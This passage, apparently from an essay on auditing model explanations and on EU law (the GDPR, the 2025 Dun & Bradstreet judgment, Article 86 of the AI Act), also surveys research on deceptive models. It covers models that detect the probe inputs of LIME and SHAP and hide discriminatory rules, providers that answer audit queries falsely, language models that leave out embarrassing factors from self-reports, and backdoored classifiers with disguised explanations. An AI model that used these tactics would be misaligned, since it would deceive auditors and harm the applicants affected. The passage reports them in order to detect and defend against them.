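An examiner who may choose the inputs has an advantage over one who collects letters, because she can submit applications from inside the region instead of waiting for them to appear. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is to give examiners more access to the model, but they leave open what kind of access would be enough. An examiner who can submit applications can also test for discrimination directly, so the 2022 dilemma applies again.

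### When explanations save queries

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) show in *XAudit* that explanations are not always redundant for an examiner with query access, because they sometimes help her a great deal in auditing a model. Their examiner wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a feature such as sex, meaning that two applicants who differ only in sex can receive different decisions.

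Without explanations, she can submit random pairs of this kind until one pair gets different decisions. If 1% of all pairs do, she needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one. If she knows that the model is linear and the bank truthfully supplies the nearest counterfactual, she can find out with one query whether the model uses sex. The shortest path from the applicant to the decision boundary runs in the direction of the model's weights, so sex differs between the applicant and the counterfactual exactly when its weight is not zero.

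Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor for a linear model may be truthful but cover only points from which the examiner learns nothing new about the boundary, and then she saves no queries. With typical anchors on the Adult census data, she needed fewer than half as many queries as without them to estimate the model equally well. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path of conditions that led to the decision as the explanation. On a credit dataset with trees of depth 15, their method took 54 queries on average to find that the tree used sex, against 905 for random testing.

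I don't think this contradicts Bordt and colleagues, but it shows that "redundant" needs qualifying. Sensitivity to sex depends only on the model's decisions, so an examiner with unlimited queries can always discover it without explanations. Explanations can reduce the number of queries, but Yadav and colleagues assume that the provider tells the truth and that the examiner knows the type of model. A bank with something to hide could choose the uninformative anchors without lying.

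Yadav and colleagues also consider a provider who gives correct decisions but false explanations. The examiner can check how often an anchor holds by sampling people from its region, but she needs on the order of 1/Δ² queries to measure this share to within Δ, while random testing for a sensitivity of the same size needs on the order of 1/Δ. For Δ = 1%, that is 10,000 queries against 100, ignoring constant factors. They therefore recommend auditing without anchors when the provider is likely to lie, which matches the 2022 advice. For a counterfactual, one query confirms that the named input gets the other decision, but confirming that no closer input does can be computationally hard.

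An examiner who uses the provider's explanations should still choose some of her checks independently of them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies language models that report which factors influenced their answers, when an auditor can verify only some of those factors. If the report determines which factors the auditor verifies, a model can benefit from leaving out an embarrassing one. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report removes this incentive. In the loan case, the examiner would sometimes test the effect of sex even though the bank never mentions it.

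In one setting, explanations reveal something that decisions alone do not. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines language-model classifiers that an attacker has tampered with so that a hidden trigger changes the label. The written explanation often doesn't fit the changed label, so a single query can reveal the tampering. But in these cases the attacker has usually altered only the label. When the attacker also disguises the explanation, much of the signal disappears, and a bank that writes its own explanations could disguise them too.

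### Detecting manipulation

A dishonest provider can manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. Both methods query the model on artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person's. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can detect these records and apply a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. The explanation then describes the harmless rule.

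*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a way to detect a model that switches rules when it is given artificial records. The examiner needs query access and a sample of real people. She compares the model's decision on each record with its decisions on the most similar real people. If this pattern fits the artificial records much less well than the real ones, the model is probably switching rules. The researchers tested the method on data about reoffending, German borrowers and crime in American communities. A suitable threshold separated every model that switched rules from every model that did not. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked, but for LIME it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, which would be hard to find for an examiner who does not already know which models switch rules. The researchers also repaired the explanations by discarding implausible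 artificial records. In the reoffending example, race then reappeared among the most important features.

This test detects one particular trick, but it cannot detect when a bank picks the most convenient of several standard explanation methods.

A provider could also undermine direct testing by answering queries falsely. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the decision while looking plausible. An auditor who saw only yes/no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries she made and however powerful her auditing model. When she could also see the model's raw score and all its internal layers, her average score rose to about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were small classifiers with five features, so the figures may not carry over to a bank's model. But an auditor can learn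 little from queries without some assurance that the answers come from the model that makes the real decisions. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party who answers the queries.

### Proving that the explanation was computed correctly

Cryptography can provide part of this assurance without a third party. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) accept the 2022 criticism and try to make LIME usable by an applicant who does not trust the bank. They combine a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. To make the commitment, the bank publishes a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, so it cannot later substitute other weights. The zero-knowledge proof lets the applicant check that the bank carried out a computation correctly on those weights, without learning anything else about them.

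The applicant sends a random number with her record. The bank combines it with a random number that it committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered copies of her record LIME will use, so neither side can steer the selection. The bank then proves that it generated the copies properly, that the committed model produced their scores, and that the weighted sum it returns is close to the best fit. For the last step, it supplies a second set of numbers from which the applicant's software can verify that no other weighted sum would fit much better, so the bank does not have to repeat the search for the best fit inside the proof.

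On three standard datasets, two of them about credit, producing a proof for an ordinary LIME explanation of a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for the nearest point with the other decision took nearly five minutes to prove. These figures seem acceptable for a loan decision, but larger models would require more computation. The networks tested had only two layers of 16 units each, the random forests had five or six trees, and the bank's side ran on a server with 64 processors.

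The method prevents a bank from inventing explanations, from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, and from changing LIME's settings for an inconvenient applicant. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent the bank from training a biased model to produce harmless-looking LIME explanations. Ruling that out would also require a proof about the training.

Even without such a trick, a correct computation doesn't show that LIME was the right method. The bank chooses the method, its settings and the model before it commits to them. In the earlier example, SHAP attributed the decision to either income or savings, depending on the reference dataset. Both computations were correct, and a similar system for SHAP could certify either one. Committing in advance does help, because the bank can no longer choose separately for each applicant. A regulator could also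 prescribe the method, but the applicant might still learn little about a complicated model from the explanation, for the reasons behind the informativeness theorem.

The same cryptographic tools can also prove statements about the model directly. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier systems that verify the fairness or accuracy of a confidential model. A proof of fairness is more relevant to an applicant who suspects discrimination than a proof about LIME. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol that also reduces auditors' work. The owner evaluates the model on a shared public sample of n records, and each later auditor needs to evaluate only on the order of √n records to verify the reported statistics.

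A loan applicant may want to know what to change. If the bank tells her that 10,000 euros more income would have got her the loan, a proof of one prediction by the committed model is enough to confirm it, but the bank still chooses which counterfactual to give her.

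## What European Union law requires

A bank's freedom to choose among explanations depends partly on what the applicant can legally demand. The two most important European Union laws here are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. When the Tübingen group wrote about both in 2022, the AI Act was still a draft, and the EU's highest court had not yet ruled on whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

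### The reading of 2022

Bordt and colleagues called it a persistent myth that EU law requires every AI-based decision to be explainable. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, while Article 15 lets a person ask at any time, including after a refusal. Because all three articles use the same words, it was unclear whether someone who asks after a decision should get more than a general description of the system.

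Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. They are allowed only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR mentions an "explanation" of the decision only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding in the way that articles are. Official guidance advised controllers to find "simple ways" of telling people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the algorithm. Bordt and colleagues thought this left a lot uncertain.

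Article 13 of the draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. "Users" meant organisations such as the bank, so the applicant would have gained nothing directly. The accompanying recital provided for only a "certain degree" of transparency, through documentation and instructions. Bordt and colleagues concluded that the draft arguably imposed a duty to make the system's general functioning understandable, but no duty to explain in the computer scientist's sense. Others had read the same article as requiring explainability. The preparatory documents did not settle the matter, because an EU expert group had treated explainability as part of transparency in some passages and used a separate ethical principle called "explicability" in others.

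Bordt and colleagues asked the legislators to state in the final text whether explainability was a separate duty or only part of transparency. The answer would affect which models a bank could use. They argued that if the law required the processing of input data to be entirely traceable, nobody could use black boxes in high-risk applications. They did not recommend this reading, since other measures might achieve the same aims without excluding such models from fields like healthcare. They expected the Court of Justice of the European Union to decide what the GDPR requires.

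### The Court's ruling on credit scores

The Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, even though its profiling had led to the refusal.

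An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcement concluded that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the next court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

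The Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Its main argument was that nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also relied on Recital 71, which is not binding, to interpret Article 15. Bordt and colleagues were still correct that the GDPR contains no general right to explanation, since this one covers only automated decisions with significant effects. For those decisions, however, the Court removed the uncertainty they had described.

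The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the system's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It also held that the agency must explain any difference between the actual profiling and the result it gave CK.

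The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A controller that considers some of the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. This procedure could matter more for checking explanations than the explanation itself, because an authority that has the formula and other people's scores can run tests that are impossible for an applicant with a single letter.

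The Vienna court had also asked whether CK herself must be able to verify that the decision was based on the information she received. The Court of Justice did not impose such a requirement, and it did not adopt the expert's list. It also did not have to deal with a model that nobody can follow. The expert's factors, values and intervals suggest a points table, which a short explanation can describe accurately. The judgment gives less guidance to a bank that uses a large neural network, because no short explanation matches the network's whole calculation.

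### Article 86 of the AI Act

The legislators responded to the request for clarity by adding a separate right to explanation, although Bordt and colleagues had asked only that the text be clear. The Commission's initial proposal did not include this right, according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, but the text negotiated between the EU institutions did. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it had successfully called for such a right.

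Under the current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the loan example, the deployer is the bank, even if it bought the model from someone else. The bank must explain what part the system played in the decision and set out the "main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

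Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, and EU or national law can create further exceptions. It also applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the same right. After the 2025 judgment, the GDPR covers many decisions that a machine makes alone, so Article 86 should matter most when a loan officer makes the decision after looking at the model's score. This division is not sharp, because the Court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The AlgoSoc commentary, written shortly before the Act's adoption, accepts that the new right adds little if the GDPR already contains one, but argues that it can still be useful.

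It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment postpones the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III, including the transparency duty in Article 13, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also notes. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026.

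Two other provisions make it doubtful that the right will have much effect before December 2027. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems on the market or in use before the postponed date, unless the design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, this covers every Annex III system in use today. A bank that did not change the design of its loan model could remain outside the Act even after 2027, and applicants would have to rely on the GDPR. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

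Official guidance has so far focused on other questions. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (IAPP, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). It later published a draft and accepted comments until 23 July (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the transparency duty, and on Articles 25 and 26, but not on Article 86. The harmonised technical standards are late too. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how standards organisations develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

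Tübingen researchers now belong to the bodies that advise on implementing the Act. Finck joined the Act's Scientific Panel in July 2026, and the university's CZS Institute for AI and Law joined its Advisory Forum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum elected its first two co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November.

### An account of the model or grounds for a challenge?

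A bank that refuses an applicant could describe how the model turned her record into a score. It could also justify the refusal by naming its criteria and the facts it relied on, so that she can dispute them. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Bordt and colleagues quote, argues that data protection law requires a justification of the decision rather than an explanation of its heuristics. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban similarly want people to be able to challenge the "normative grounds" of a decision.

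If the law requires a justification, it matters less that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the repayments would take up more than 40% of her income. Without knowing how the model works, she can show that the bank recorded her income wrongly or argue that 40% is an unreasonable limit. But a bank that writes its justification after the decision may choose a respectable criterion that she fails, even though the model would still have refused her if she had met it. She could then prove that her income was recorded wrongly and still not get the loan.

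The purpose of the 2025 judgment is to let people contest decisions, and the Court accepts that a complete description of the calculation would not help them. But the explanation must concern the principles "actually applied", so a persuasive but invented justification would not be enough. The strictest reading from 2022 is also unlikely under the GDPR, because the Court does not require a controller to trace every step for the person affected, and nothing in the judgment prohibits black boxes as such.

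Article 86 refers to the "main elements of the decision taken" and does not repeat the words "actually applied". These elements could be the features that moved the model's score, or the considerations that led the loan officer to follow it. Under Recital 171 of the Act, explanations should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which suggests that they are meant to support contestation. Günther and colleagues acknowledge, citing Nannini (2024) and Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), that scholars are still debating the interpretation, but they think it is clear that a developer cannot simply invent an explanation and must ground it in the decision function and the person's data.

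### Whether post-hoc methods are enough

The judgment offers some support for using post-hoc methods for compliance. A bank that runs a neural network cannot satisfy the Court by publishing the network's weights, but a post-hoc method can produce the kind of short, readable statement the Court has in mind. The Court's suggestion about varying the personal data also resembles the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

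Panigutti and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* that the draft Act neither required explainable-AI methods nor banned black boxes. In their view, it relied mainly on human oversight and transparency, including documentation. If so, a post-hoc explanation does not have to satisfy the law on its own, and the bank can combine it with a description of the training data, the known error rates and its staff's part in the decision. An explanation under Article 86 needs some such addition anyway, because a list of SHAP values does not show what role the AI system had in the procedure.

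In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz and colleagues (2024) examined several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability, and derived from each the properties that an explanation would need. The requirements differed between areas, and existing methods did not fully meet them. The most serious shortcomings concerned whether an explanation is correct and how confident one can be in it. This is a problem under a judgment that requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, since a LIME explanation only approximates the model's behaviour for cases similar to one person's.

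In *The Explanation Dialogues*, State and colleagues (2025) gave legal experts explanations of a credit decision in an online questionnaire and discussed them in follow-up interviews, with the GDPR as the main legal background. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought that important information was missing. The study also discusses the differing interests of the controller and the person affected, the conflict at the centre of the 2022 paper. As a qualitative study of experts, it shows which objections lawyers raise, but it cannot predict how a court would rule. Applicants without legal training might struggle with other parts of the explanations.

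The Tübingen researchers are the most sceptical. In 2025, Günther and colleagues found it "hard to imagine" that current local post-hoc algorithms could be appropriate under the AI Act. They cite their theorem and argue that legislators surely did not have uninformative explanations in mind when drafting Article 86. They leave open whether explanations with extra information about the model would be good enough.

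Their theorem alone cannot establish this legal conclusion. It concerns how much an explanation reveals about the model's behaviour on other inputs, which neither Article 86 nor the GDPR expressly requires an explanation to show. Whether an applicant needs such information depends on what she wants to challenge. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she mainly needs to know which data it used, and the 2025 judgment entitles her to learn this. If she suspects that the model disadvantages people of her ethnic origin, she needs to know how it treats other applicants. The theorem is much more relevant to this second challenge, because a local explanation of a complex model may reveal nothing about how it treats them.

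The Court's wording also does not clearly stop a bank from choosing the explanation that suits it. A bank could pick the least embarrassing of many true counterfactuals and still tell the applicant truthfully how different data would have changed the result. A court could find that this does not adequately describe the principles actually applied, but the judgment contains no rule for choosing among true explanations. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, whom the 2022 paper cites, had warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation distracts people from more effective remedies.

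Some provisions of the AI Act fit the Tübingen group's preferred alternative of testing the model directly. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain documentation about a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for the Act. If the documents are insufficient, they can ask that authority to organise technical tests of the system. The Digital Omnibus also allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias. An applicant cannot use Article 86 to submit test applications herself, so she would have to persuade one of the public bodies to investigate.
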